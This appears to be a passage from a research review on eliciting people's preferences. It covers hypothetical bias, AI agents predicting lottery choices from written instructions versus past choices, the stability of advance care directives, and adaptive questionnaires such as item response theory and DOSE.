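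Other remedies look better on average. Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's 2018 review, the warning closed 41 per cent of the gap between hypothetical and real spending, while stressing to people that their answers have consequences closed 95 per cent and asking them how certain they were closed 99 per cent. The figure for the warning fits the 20 per cent fall in stated values, since going from twice the real price to 1.6 times closes 40 per cent of the gap.

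Researchers can use certainty ratings to count an unsure yes as a no, but the result depends on how sure they require people to be, and they can easily overcorrect. Koford, in *What Differences Do Certainty and Cheap Talk Make*, found that adjusting for certainty cut values to between a quarter and a third of the original. If people had overstated by a factor of two, the adjusted estimates would be only half to two thirds of what they would really pay.

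Most of this evidence concerns averages. After the warning, 27 per cent of one group voted for the nature reserves, compared with 25 per cent of another group whose own money was at stake. A match that close is good enough for a government deciding what to protect. But it doesn't show that the people who said yes after the warning are the ones who would have paid, which anyone acting for a particular person needs to know.

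### Written instructions against past choices

Ellis and Huang tested how well each person's written instructions predicted that person's own choices. Their AI agents predicted 71 per cent of a person's new lottery choices from the instructions, and 74 per cent from 13 earlier choices.

The participants had good reason to write carefully. They received $5 plus the winnings from one lottery, which the experimenters picked at random from either the participant's own later choices or an agent's choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute on the instructions, and could look back at their 13 practice choices as they wrote. Ellis and Huang removed six people whose instructions were useless (one wrote "select A") and 23 who had pasted text in, since an AI might have written it. All this should have favoured the instructions, whereas people filling in a sign-up form haven't just made practice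 choices that they can consult.

The difference of three points is reliable but small, less than half a question out of 13. Neither kind of information helped very much. An agent that saw all 13 choices made only about one more correct prediction per person than an agent with no information. The AI model was probably not the problem, because a standard economic model of attitudes to risk, which Ellis and Huang fitted to the same choices, was right 75 per cent of the time. People may not be very consistent about lotteries, but the experimenters would have to ask them the same questions twice to find out.

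The first few choices produced most of the gain in accuracy. An agent given only two informative choices did about as well as one given the written instructions. Two easy choices, where almost everyone picks the same lottery, raised accuracy only from 65 to 68 per cent.

Instructions did worst for people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility theory, the standard economic account of decisions under risk. According to the theory, people multiply the value to them of each prize, written $u$, by its probability. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $40. Then they should also prefer a 25 per cent chance of $30 to a 20 per cent chance of $40, because the second choice only divides both probabilities by four:

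$$u(30) > 0.8\,u(40) \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.25\,u(30) > 0.2\,u(40)$$

Many people still switch to the $40, as if certainty had a value of its own. Ellis and Huang's questions could detect up to four reversals of this general kind. A quarter of the participants made none, and for them the instructions worked about as well as the choices. Each additional reversal was associated with a 4.1-point drop in accuracy for the instructions, but only a 2.6-point drop for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who make more reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Someone who cares especially about certainty has to notice this and think to mention it, but their choices will reflect it either way.

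### Knowing what you want and saying it

The instructions could have fallen short because people didn't know their own preferences or because they couldn't put them into words. Ellis and Huang favour the second explanation. Their main evidence is that instructions Claude wrote from each person's earlier choices closed most of the gap. Words like "highest" and "chance" were five times as common in people's instructions as in Claude's, while words like "expected" and "value" were seven times as common in Claude's.

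Claude worked from a record of participants' choices, so its success does not prove that they knew their own preferences. A participant who didn't know that certainty mattered to them would write the same poor instructions as one who knew but couldn't put it into words.

The experiments by Morris and colleagues on homes and films lend some support to Ellis and Huang's reading. Participants reported quite accurately how much weight they had put on each attribute, but the researchers had listed the attributes for them, whereas Ellis and Huang's participants had to write in a blank box. If the blank box was the problem, a few specific questions, such as how much money a person would give up for certainty, might work better than a free description. It is hard to be sure, because homes are also much easier to think about than lotteries.

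AI models don't always write better instructions than people do. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it predicted 71 per cent of choices using instructions it had written itself, no better than with people's own. It predicted 74 per cent using the instructions Claude had written.

The scoring treats the later choices as correct, which may be unfair to the agent. A participant might tell it always to take the higher average payment, and mean it, then pick something else out of nerves or boredom. An agent that followed the instructions would lose a point. When an agent's two sources of information pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time.

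### Picking the better agent

Participants also had to decide whether an agent given their past choices or one given their instructions should choose for them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the agent that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than chance. The problem was wrong expectations rather than carelessness, since 82 per cent picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. People who trusted their instructions expected that agent to do better, but on average the agent given their past choices did. People who trusted their past choices were right on average about which agent would do better, but they greatly overestimated its advantage.

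The 56 per cent is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks, because with only 13 questions a single lucky prediction, which nobody could have foreseen, can make one agent "better". Luck surely also accounts for some of the 46 per cent of people for whom choices worked better and some of the 28 per cent for whom instructions did. Still, a quarter or so of people doing better with instructions is too many to ignore when designing a system that would rely on choices alone. The mistaken expectations are harder to attribute to luck, because they appear in the averages of whole groups.

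However, participants had to guess how well a model would interpret their words, so picking the wrong AI agent does not necessarily mean they misjudged themselves. Seeing a few of each agent's predictions before deciding might have helped them a good deal.

Lotteries are also close to ideal for learning preferences from choices, because they consist only of amounts and probabilities and the new pairs closely resembled the old ones. Outside the laboratory, the next decision may be quite unlike the last. For example, past bookings would not reveal that someone who has only booked business trips is now planning a honeymoon, but that person could say so in one sentence.

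The participants also wrote their instructions only once, and nobody replied. A financial adviser who read "go for the highest chance of winning" would probably have asked whether that still held if the other prize were ten times as large. A language model could ask the same question.

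## Treatment wishes recorded before serious illness worsens

Doctors can't ask a patient in a coma what treatment they want, so many health systems encourage people to record their wishes in an advance directive while they are still able to. Carr and Luth (2017), in *Advance Care Planning*, describe its two usual forms in the United States: a living will, which sets out the treatment a person would or wouldn't want, and a durable power of attorney for health care, which lets someone else decide for them. Advance care planning is the wider process of thinking about future care, discussing it with family and doctors, and recording the result.

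People may fill in an advance directive years before it is needed, and they may be unable to correct it when it is needed. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* that policies promoting directives therefore assume that people's choices stay the same over time, even when their health changes.

### Two reviews with opposite conclusions

Auriemma and colleagues found 24 studies that followed people's wishes about end-of-life care over time and had enough data to calculate the share of wishes that stayed the same. In 17 of them, more than 70 per cent of preferences were stable. Wishes to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one, and people who had already done some advance care planning changed their wishes less than those who hadn't. The studies' methods differed too much for their results to be pooled.

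Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. They reviewed 25 more recent studies, with 5,711 patients. In 10 of these studies, at least half the patients had changed their goals or preferences at least once.

The two reviews' numbers conflict less than their conclusions, since in the other 15 studies most patients never changed their preferences. The reviews also measured stability differently. Auriemma and colleagues accepted either the percentage of people whose preferences were stable or the percentage of all preferences that were stable. A patient who later changes one of ten answers about treatments has kept 90 per cent of those preferences, but still counts as a patient who changed. Murali and colleagues counted a single change at any point in a study as instability, and used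 the highest percentage when a study reported several.

The newer review also included only seriously ill patients, but this may not explain why it found less stability. These patients' health, mood and understanding of their illness can change quickly, yet Auriemma and colleagues had found that their wishes were more stable than those of older people without a serious illness. If that pattern holds, including only seriously ill patients should have pushed the newer review's results towards stability.

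The number of interviews is a better explanation. Murali and colleagues say the earlier evidence came from studies in which patients had only two interviews, a short time apart, whereas about half of the studies they reviewed had more than two and some had seven. Among the 15 studies they rated as good, the share of patients who changed their wishes was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview.

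### How small changes add up

Suppose that each time people repeat an answer, there is a 10 per cent chance that it differs from the one before. After one repeat, 10 per cent of people have changed. After six repeats, only those who gave the same answer every time still count as stable, and everyone else has changed at least once:

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$$

The percentage of patients classed as "unstable" rises from 10 to 47 even though no patient has become more changeable. The rise averages just over 7 points per additional interview, close to what Murali and colleagues found, but with so few studies the match may be a coincidence.

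For *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* (2019), Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues asked 104 patients, whose oncologists expected them to live six months at most, whether they would rather prolong life or be comfortable. A month later, 81 per cent gave the same answer. After up to three monthly follow-ups, 68 per cent had never changed their answer. If every patient had kept the same 19 per cent chance of changing at each follow-up, that figure would have been about 64 per cent, after allowing for those who missed later interviews. The share who never changed therefore fell because patients had more chances to change, not because they became less stable as the study went on.

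Some of the differences may be mistakes rather than changes of mind. If people's wishes never changed but they gave the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, because they were tired or misread the question, two of their answers would differ in about 10 per cent of cases. Over seven interviews, about 30 per cent of these people would seem to have changed their minds at least once. This is lower than the 47 per cent expected from six independent 10 per cent chances of change, because a mistake usually produces two changes, one away from the real answer and one back to it.

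Lasting changes of mind should become more common as the years pass, whereas the number of slips in answering depends on how often patients are asked. In Murali and colleagues' analysis, the length of a study made no difference to how many patients changed their answers. This fits slips or passing moods better than a steady drift in what people want, but the evidence comes from 15 very different studies and isn't conclusive.

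A doctor holding a directive needs to know how likely the latest recorded wish is to match what the patient wants today. The percentage of people who ever change their answer doesn't measure this, because someone who wavered and then returned to the original answer still has an accurate directive. For Jabbarian and colleagues' patients, the likelihood of a match was 81 per cent after a month. The patients had split almost evenly between the two options, so chance alone would produce about 50 per cent agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, is roughly 0.6. That is a little below the average for structured psychiatric interviews, and not good enough to rely on without checking when the patient can still answer.

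People look much steadier when they are asked whether they have changed their minds. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) spent six years following several thousand Dutch people who already had an advance directive. Every 18 months, those who had been through a major event, such as an illness or a bereavement, reported whether it had changed their views on the end of life. About 97 per cent said their views were the same or stronger. Van Wijmen and colleagues believe this largely answers the critics of directives.

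But they did not ask people to state their wishes again, so they could not compare the answers. People who have changed their minds can sincerely believe that they haven't, as Bem and McConnell's essay writers did. The participants also belonged to two associations that supply directives, in a country where only 7 per cent of people have one, so they probably had firmer views than most. In the larger association, between 6 and 10 per cent of those who had been through such an event altered their directive or wrote a new one in each period. This was several times the share who said their views had changed, though some may only have been clarifying the wording.

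### Broad goals and particular treatments

Even if people's views on ventilators and feeding tubes change, their broader goals might still be steady enough to guide a decision. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (Etkind, Lovell and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 82 frail people in south London, with a median age of 84, who had recently been acutely ill. They rated the importance of six goals from 0 to 4, and again after 12 and 24 weeks if they could. A rating counted as stable if it never moved by more than one point.

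The importance of extending life was stable for 61 per cent of participants. The importance of each of the other five goals (quality of life, independence, comfort, supporting loved ones and staying out of hospital) was stable for at least 80 per cent. But 82 per cent of participants changed their choice of the most important goal at least once.

Most people rated all five of the steadier goals as important throughout, so a small change in their ratings could change which goal ranked highest. High ratings for everything also give doctors little guidance, since doctors rarely need to ask whether a patient wants to be comfortable. The hard decisions are about whether to extend life when doing so would compromise the other goals. Participants disagreed most about extending life, which 32 to 43 per cent rated as important, and their ratings of it were also the least consistent.

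For *Same, same, but different*, Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021) asked 52 Swedes, most of them retired and in good health, to choose the ten things that would matter most at the end of their lives. Participants could pick from 37 printed cards or write their own. About ten months later, they put a median of 60 per cent of the same cards back in their top ten. Picking ten of the 37 at random both times would give an overlap of about 27 per cent. One participant's first choice changed from "To have my teddy bear with me" to being entitled to euthanasia.

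People's reasons seemed to change less than their choices of card. One participant wrote a card about being able to stop eating when the end was near, and at the second interview wrote one about refusing nutritional drinks so that the body could die naturally. A strict comparison would count this as a change, though the idea is much the same. Eneslätt and colleagues conclude that a conversation is a better guide than the ranking alone.

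Murali and colleagues, however, found no difference in stability between broad goals and preferences about treatments or the place of death. Only one of their 25 studies had asked the same patients about both goals and treatments, so they were mostly comparing different people who had answered different questions. In that study, patients who changed their goals also tended to change their minds about having a heart pump implanted. There is little other evidence. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, found 39 studies of older people, which used 48 measures of preferences. Of these, 26 were about particular treatments and only four about general goals.

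Even a stable goal may not determine which treatment to give. Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning*, note that a wish to keep one's dignity or be free from pain is too general to decide most treatments. A specific instruction, however sincere, may not fit what happens later. They give the example of a patient who refuses a ventilator with lung cancer in mind, then has acute heart failure that a short time on a ventilator could treat.

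### Imagining life with an illness

A person filling in a directive has to guess how they will feel in a condition they may never have experienced. Projection bias makes this harder. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) defines it as exaggerating how closely our future tastes will resemble our present ones. Someone who has always been active may be sure that life in a wheelchair would be unbearable, because they imagine it with the tastes and habits they have now.

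Sudore and Fried write that people often can't picture themselves coping with a disability, and say they would refuse aggressive treatment if they became disabled. Once they are disabled, they are often more willing to accept even invasive treatment with limited benefits. Other patients instead come to prefer comfort to a longer life.

People can also change their minds about a condition without experiencing it. Lisa Lockhart, Peter Ditto and colleagues asked older adults whether they would consider certain states of health better or worse than death. According to *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a summary of the study, between a quarter and a third of those who had rated a coma or constant uncontrolled pain as worse than death later rated it as better. Very few of them can have been in a coma between interviews, so most had not changed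 their minds by adapting to one. Changes were more common when the interviews were further apart, which is hard to explain by mistakes in answering alone.

Patients' wishes also vary with mood. Murali and colleagues cite a study that asked terminally ill patients every 12 hours about their will to live, and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotions. In one of the studies they reviewed, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift their goals from length of life towards quality of life. In another, patients in distress were more likely to change where they wanted to die, but some switched to home and others to an institution. The evidence on physical health is also mixed. One study found that patients who felt unwell changed their preferred place of death more often, and another found that they changed it less often.

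Misunderstanding the prognosis is easier to correct, because a doctor can explain it before recording what the patient wants. In Murali and colleagues' review, three of the four studies that examined such misunderstanding linked it to changed preferences, and in one of them patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive care. Information about the illness can also change answers. In *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video*, people's wishes for their own care depended on whether they had watched clips showing that life with dementia could still be good. This effect makes it harder to record what people already want, though a wish based on a false picture of dementia is hardly worth protecting.

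Ticking an option on the form in advance can also change the answer. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave real directives to 132 patients with incurable chest diseases. Some forms had comfort already ticked as the goal of care, some had extending life ticked, and the rest had no ticks. Patients could cross out a tick and choose something else. Of those who returned the form, 77 per cent chose comfort when it was already ticked, 61 per cent when nothing was, and 43 per cent when extending life was.

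The researchers then explained what they had done and read the choices back. Only two of the 95 patients who had returned forms wanted to reconsider, and neither changed their treatment choices. A retest the next day would probably have shown highly consistent answers, even though the pre-ticked options had influenced many of them. Halpern and colleagues suggest that patients may not have deep-seated preferences about such care. That can't be true of everyone, because 43 per cent of those whose forms had life extension pre-ticked crossed that choice out.

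### Whether directives help relatives decide

When patients can't speak for themselves, a relative often decides for them, and a directive should help the relative choose what the patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that this is hard to test directly because nobody can find out what treatment patients want once they are incapacitated. Researchers instead give patients and relatives the same imaginary scenarios and compare their answers. In a review of 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs, relatives wrongly predicted the patient's answer about a third of the time.

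*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, 2001) reports a trial with 401 people aged 65 or over and their surrogates, the relatives or others they had chosen to make decisions for them. Some surrogates read a directive the patient had written about particular scenarios, and others read one about the patient's values. In half of the groups with a directive, surrogates also discussed it with the patient. The surrogates then predicted whether the patient would want each of four treatments in nine scenarios. Neither directive, with or without discussion, made surrogates significantly more accurate than those who had seen no directive.

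When patients had no earlier directive, the conversations made both patients and surrogates feel more comfortable and believe that the surrogate understood the patient's wishes better. This may be valuable in itself, but it could also make surrogates more confident in guesses that are no more accurate than before.

An earlier, much smaller trial also found little benefit. In *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, 30 older women and their surrogates took part in discussions of the women's values. In 27 of 30 situations, these pairs agreed no more than 30 other pairs who hadn't taken part in such discussions.

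A discussion led by a doctor may help surrogates predict patients' wishes more accurately. In *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022) studied 58 pairs of patients and surrogates in a Portuguese palliative care service. Half of the pairs discussed the patient's directive with a doctor for most of an hour, while the others discussed the patient's symptoms. A month later, agreement between patient and surrogate had improved on 8 of 12 questions in the first group and on 3 of 12 in the second. Agreement on resuscitation rose from 72 to 83 per cent in the first group and fell from 66 to 62 per cent in the second. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with 29 pairs in each group, only a large effect would have been.

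All these trials score relatives against patients' questionnaire answers, but patients don't always give the same answers when asked again, so even a relative who knew the patient perfectly would get some wrong. That doesn't explain the result of Ditto's trial, though, because surrogates who had seen a directive should still have scored higher than those who hadn't. Some surrogates may have been predicting what they would want for themselves, a possibility that Martins and colleagues raise.

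### Deciding in advance or at the time

Sudore and Fried conclude that the objective of advance care planning should change from making treatment decisions early to preparing patients and relatives to make them with doctors when they are needed. They recommend choosing a suitable surrogate, revisiting the patient's values as the illness develops, and agreeing how much freedom the surrogate has to depart from those values. Fifteen years later, Murali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and add that even repeated discussions may not keep up with changes in what patients want.

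Up to 76 per cent of patients can't take part in some or all of the decisions at the end of their lives, according to Sudore and Fried, so preparing for decisions in the moment often means preparing someone else to make them. Relatives find this harder when they don't know what the patient would have wanted, which is one reason Sudore and Fried would keep directives as one piece of information among several.

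Others think this gives directives too little weight. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* draws on an argument by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who hold that a directive is an act and not merely evidence of what someone would choose. A will, for example, disposes of a person's property whether or not it accurately predicts what they would have wanted when they died. If Buchanan and Brock are right, survey findings that people's wishes often change don't make a directive invalid, because people can revise it while they are competent.

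Some patients' preferences change after they record their wishes. *Advance care planning in Parkinson's disease* raises the question of why earlier preferences should override later ones. This is hardest to answer when a patient can no longer weigh up a medical decision but still shows what they like and dislike. A refusal written ten years ago may have been a deliberate choice, but the patient had never been in that condition and may have imagined it inaccurately.

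The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Sudore and Fried accept that a written record may suit patients who are severely ill, have stable preferences and want one. A directive is strongest when it refuses a particular treatment because of a long-held belief, and weakest when it comes from a healthy person guessing about a disability. Patients can also decide how much authority their answers should have. Most want their relatives to have some leeway, and Sudore and Fried suggest asking whether there are any decisions a relative should never change.

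## Questionnaires that choose each question from earlier answers

Most living wills and surveys ask everyone the same questions. Someone who has refused resuscitation, a ventilator and a feeding tube still has to answer a question about dialysis, though their answer is fairly easy to guess. An adaptive questionnaire uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next, so it can replace the dialysis question with one whose answer is harder to predict. Branching psychiatric interviews do a simple version of this, but their designers set the branches by hand.

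A fully adaptive questionnaire starts with a list of what the person might be like and a probability for each possibility. A computer works out which question would reduce the uncertainty most on average, asks it, and uses the answer to update the probabilities. It repeats this until the estimate is precise enough or another question isn't worth asking. *FRIDA*, a screening questionnaire for hospital patients, works this way. It asks between 4 and 25 questions about demoralisation, anxiety, irritability and depression, and its stopping rules include a maximum error for each. One 46-year-old man answered only six questions: two about demoralisation, two about irritability, and one each about depression and anxiety.

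### What a question is worth

The statistician Dennis Lindley described in 1956 how to compare experiments by the information they yield, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts. He measured uncertainty by entropy, which comes from information theory. If $p_k$ is the probability that a person is of type $k$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

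$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, H_a$$

Here $P(a \mid q)$ is the chance of getting answer $a$, and $H_a$ is the entropy that would remain after it.

Suppose a service has eight equally likely types of user, so the entropy is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If everybody answers correctly, a question that splits the types into two groups of four leaves four types and 2 bits of entropy. It gains 1 bit, so three questions that each halve the remaining types identify the user's type. A less even split gains less. "Are you the fourth type?" identifies the type one time in eight but otherwise leaves seven types, so it gains only 0.54 bits on average.

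People also make mistakes. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong at random, even a question that splits the types in half gains only

$$1 - \left(0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1} + 0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9}\right) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

Identifying someone's type takes at least about 5.7 questions on average (three bits divided by 0.53), and in practice more. Asking each of the three questions once gets all three answers right for only 73 per cent of people. Asking each three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 92 per cent, but takes nine questions. A form that asks a third time only when the first two answers disagree gives the same results with 6.5 questions on average, because a third answer can't change the majority when the first two agree.

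If nobody made mistakes in this example, adaptivity would save nothing, since the designers could print the three questions on paper. But adaptivity also helps when the best follow-up depends on the last answer. For example, someone who refuses to fly doesn't need to be asked which airline they prefer. *Leveraged Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an adaptive sequence beats every fixed set of the same length. It also warns that choosing the best single question each time, as most practical systems do, can miss questions that are informative only in combination. Looking further ahead fixes this but takes much more computation. A designer can also work out all the branches beforehand, as in the decision trees that some recommender systems use for new users.

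The most informative question may be a bad one to ask if it is costly or people often skip it. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) divides each question's expected information gain by its cost, and *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) weights the gain by the chance that people will answer. Under the second method, a 1-bit question that half of users skip is worth less than a 0.6-bit question that everyone answers. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) uses expected information gain to choose the questions a language model asks in conversation.

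### Matching the question to the person

Computerised adaptive testing is common in education and psychology. It relies on item response theory, a family of statistical models that, as *From Development to Validation* explains, place people and questions on the same scale. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a person answers correctly, or says yes, is

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

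The person's level, $\theta$, might be their ability in arithmetic or their taste for adventure. The question's difficulty, $b$, is the level at which half of people say yes, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates people above that level from people below it. The information a question provides about someone at level $\theta$ is

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(\theta)\,\bigl(1 - P(\theta)\bigr)$$

A question provides the most information when yes and no are equally likely. With $a = 2$, a question exactly at the person's level provides 1 unit of information. If the same question is two points too easy, the person says yes 98 per cent of the time and the information falls to 0.07, so it would take about 14 such questions to learn as much. The standard error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information, and the computer can stop asking questions once that error is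 small enough.

The savings over long fixed questionnaires are large. The World Health Organization's quality-of-life questionnaire has a short version with 26 questions and a full one with 100. In simulations for *Adjusting for cross-cultural differences in computer-adaptive tests of quality of life*, which used data from four countries, adaptive versions matched their reliability with an average of 12.5 and 18.5 questions. An earlier simulation, *Electronic Quality of Life Assessment Using Computer-Adaptive Testing*, found somewhat smaller savings of 43 and 75 per cent. (Questionnaires like these have several answer options per question, so they need an extended version of the formula.)

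But some of this saving comes from leaving out weak questions, which a shorter fixed form could also do. *Measuring satisfaction with orthotic and prosthetic devices* allows a fairer comparison, because it tested a fixed form of seven questions alongside adaptive forms that drew on the same bank of 15. Scores had a standard deviation of about 10:

| Form | Correlation with score on all 15 questions | Average standard error | People with the highest possible score |
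|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 7 questions | 0.98 | 3.3 | 10.3% |
| Adaptive, 4 questions | 0.96 | 3.5 | 10.7% |
| Adaptive, 7 questions | 0.99 | 2.9 | 7.1% |
| All 15 questions | | 2.5 | 5.6% |

All the correlations are inflated because the answers in each short form also count towards the full score. Still, a well-chosen fixed form does nearly as well as an adaptive one of the same length. The adaptive form's clearest advantage is with very satisfied people, whom the fixed form more often groups together at the top of the scale.

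Few of these studies gave people the adaptive questions twice. *Assessing mental health service user and carer involvement in physical health care* retested a fixed scale of 19 questions after two weeks and found a correlation of 0.70. A simulated adaptive version with ten questions correlated at 0.95 with the full scale. If the difference between the short and full scores varies at random between the two occasions, the adaptive version's retest correlation would be about $0.95^2 \times 0.70$, or 0.63. Asking nine fewer questions would therefore make the scores slightly less stable.

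### Trading one feature against another

Market researchers often need to know how much each feature of a product matters to a buyer. In conjoint analysis, respondents compare whole products, and a statistical model works backwards to the value of each feature. The simplest model adds the values up:

$$u = \sum_k w_k x_k$$

where $x_k$ describes the product's $k$-th feature and $w_k$ is its value to this person. Anyone who chooses product A over product B, and makes no mistake, must have values that satisfy

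$$\sum_k w_k \left(x_k^A - x_k^B\right) \geq 0$$

Each choice therefore rules out part of the range of possible values. For example, a laptop bag might have an optional handle and an optional pocket, each worth between $0 and $20 to the buyer. On a graph with one value on each axis, the possibilities fill a square. If the buyer would pay $10 extra for the handle, only the half with handle values of at least $10 remains. The handle's value now has a $10 range and the pocket's still has a $20 range, so the next question should be about the pocket.

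With more features, the square becomes a many-sided solid called a polyhedron, and each question should cut it across its longest direction. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2003) develops this approach for choices between products. Its simulations suggest that the approach works best when people differ a lot and care a lot about the features.

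Toubia, Simester and colleagues, in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, tested a related version with real purchases, which avoids hypothetical bias in the final choice. They randomly assigned 330 people to different ways of choosing questions about laptop bags. Each person then had $100 to spend on one of five bags, and kept the bag and the change. The polyhedral questions did well at predicting both further survey answers and which bag people took. In simulations with few questions, they came first or joint first in every setting. With many questions, well-designed fixed sets did better in some settings. A long survey includes most of the useful questions anyway, so choosing their order carefully helps less.

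Participants made the purchase right after answering the questions, so it is weak evidence of whether they would have wanted the same bag a month later. Later sales matched the survey's predictions about features, but sales figures cover the whole market rather than individual buyers.

### Ten questions about lotteries

Economists have used adaptive questions to measure attitudes to risk, and there the evidence on stability is better. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, introduced a method called dynamically optimised sequential experimentation, or DOSE. It assumes that people value winning or losing an amount $x$ according to

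$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\rho} & \text{for a gain} \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{\rho} & \text{for a loss} \end{cases}$$

Someone with a $\rho$ below 1 is cautious about gambling for gains, and someone with a $\lambda$ above 1 weighs losses more than gains of the same size. With $\rho = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, for example, losing $5 is as bad as winning $10 is good, so the person would be indifferent between nothing and an even chance of winning $10 or losing $5. If a respondent accepts this gamble, their $\lambda$ is probably lower than 2, and the next question might offer a bigger loss.

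"Probably" matters here, because DOSE allows for mistakes. The chance of choosing option 1 over option 2 depends on how much better it is:

$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu\,(V_1 - V_2)}}$$

This is the same curve as in item response theory. The parameter $\mu$ measures how consistently the person chooses, and DOSE estimates it along with the other parameters. DOSE then picks the question with the highest expected information gain.

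The first test used 120 students' answers to 140 questions of this kind, collected earlier in other experiments. Chapman and colleagues treated the estimate from all 140 as the truth and checked how quickly the estimates from each question order approached it. Twenty questions chosen by DOSE gave estimates about as accurate as 50 in random order. After 20 questions, the DOSE estimates were off by an average of 12 per cent, and those from random order by 21 to 22 per cent.

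They also simulated 10,000 people with known preferences and compared DOSE with a price list, a standard fixed method in which people choose between a lottery and a series of increasing guaranteed amounts. The price lists were off by 36 per cent for loss aversion and 37 per cent for risk aversion. DOSE was off by 21 per cent on both after ten questions and 15 per cent after 20. The simulated people made mistakes in just the way DOSE assumes, which gives it some advantage.

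The real survey is more convincing. In 2015, 2,000 American adults answered ten DOSE questions about risk and ten about waiting for money, with real payments at stake, and 1,465 of them took the survey again about six months later. DOSE's estimates of risk aversion had a correlation of 0.45 between the two rounds, compared with 0.29 and 0.26 for two price lists. For patience, the correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.28 and 0.20. The ten DOSE questions about waiting took a median of 107 seconds, compared with 259 seconds for the first price list about waiting, including instructions. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) still reports that the method is more accurate, more stable and faster.

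A correlation of 0.45 is still low for anyone who wants to act on one person's answers six months later, and the correlation for loss aversion was even lower, at 0.40. In the simulations, ten-question estimates of loss aversion had a correlation of 0.86 with the true values, so two rounds with independent errors should correlate at about $0.86^2$, or 0.74, if nobody changes. This comparison is rough because the simulated people resembled students rather than the general public, but it suggests that much of the instability came from something other than the random mistakes included in the model, such as real changes in people's attitudes or in how they understood the task.

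Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, found higher stability for patience over a shorter period. They asked 58 students to choose between smaller, immediate rewards and larger, later ones, all hypothetical. Their model values an amount $A$ after a delay $D$ at

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

so with $k = 0.01$ per day, $100 in a hundred days is worth $50 now. On the first visit, questions chosen for information reached a retest reliability of 0.9 within seven choices, where the two tests took place during the same visit. The comparison method, a staircase that raises or lowers the immediate reward by a fixed rule after each choice, had not reached 0.9 after 42. The staircase is adaptive too, so adapting to answers doesn't guarantee efficiency.

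The reliability of the better method between visits a month apart levelled off at around 0.8 within ten choices. Ahn and colleagues mention a fixed 27-question questionnaire with retest correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 among students after 5 and 57 weeks. If the two groups of students are comparable, the adaptive method was about as reliable as the fixed questionnaire and used 17 fewer questions.

### Precise answers that are still wrong

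The case for adaptivity so far is that it reduces random error with fewer questions. Its effect on trustworthiness is limited because random error is only part of the problem. If every answer is too high by $b$ and also has a random error with standard deviation $s$, the average of $n$ answers has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Suppose a bag is worth $20 to someone who overstates what they would pay by $7 whenever no money is at stake, which is about the median exaggeration in the studies that Murphy and colleagues reviewed. If $s$ is $10, the typical error is about $12 after one answer and still more than $7 after 25, when the form's estimate is about $27, give or take $2. Choosing better questions has an effect like increasing $n$, so the form reaches the wrong value sooner and makes it look more certain.

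Chapman and colleagues' most surprising result was that 53 per cent of Americans were loss tolerant ($\lambda$ below 1), compared with an average of 22 per cent in earlier laboratory studies. The method is probably not responsible, because only 10 per cent of students and other laboratory participants were loss tolerant when measured with DOSE. Removing the people who answered fastest also made little difference. But participants were gambling with 10,000 points, worth about $10, that they had just been given, and people might well be bolder with a gift than with their own savings. If so, the gift affected all ten answers, and an eleventh question of the same kind wouldn't have revealed it. A model that took the gift into account predicted only 48 per cent of choices, against 88 per cent for the main model. This is evidence against one version of the gift explanation, but it doesn't show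 how the same people would gamble with money they need.

### Early mistakes and wrong models

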